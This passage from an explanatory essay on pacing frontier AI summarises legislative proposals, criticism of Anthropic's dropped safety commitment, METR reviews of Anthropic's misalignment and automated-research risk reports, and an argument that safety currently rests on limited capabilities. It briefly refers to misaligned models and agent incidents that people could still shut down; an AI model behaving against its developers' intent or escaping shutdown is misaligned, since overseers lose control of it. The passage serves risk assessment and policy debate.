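Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, these include outside testing, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

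Anthropic's own record is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin said Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. He also said it had told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later retracted. Amodei defended dropping the promise as necessary for flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. He also pointed to costly safety measures, such as delaying Mythos and strictly filtering biological information.

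These incidents are therefore fairly good evidence that companies will fix specific faults, and weaker evidence that they will slow down. The incidents also happened while the damage was limited and the people responsible could still shut the agents down.

### Low risk because of limited abilities

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models, those that behave in ways their developers don't intend, from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* notes. METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concluded that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well.

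Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

METR had reasoned similarly about an earlier model. In May it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because evidence outside Anthropic's original report showed that the model couldn't do research in key fields. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on that report alone. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's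 early-warning threshold for automated research.

If AI is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, it will stop being safe as they grow unless safeguards improve in time. Suppose AI would become dangerous when some ability reached ten times its present level. That would take 12 months if the ability doubled every 3.6 months, and 40 months if it doubled once a year. Slower progress would therefore give developers more than two extra years to find safeguards that work on more capable models. They would have to use that time well, because a slowdown does not by itself make a misaligned model safe.

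Nobody knows how large the margin is, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A sudden advance could also use up the margin within a single generation of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment, warning that both abilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale".
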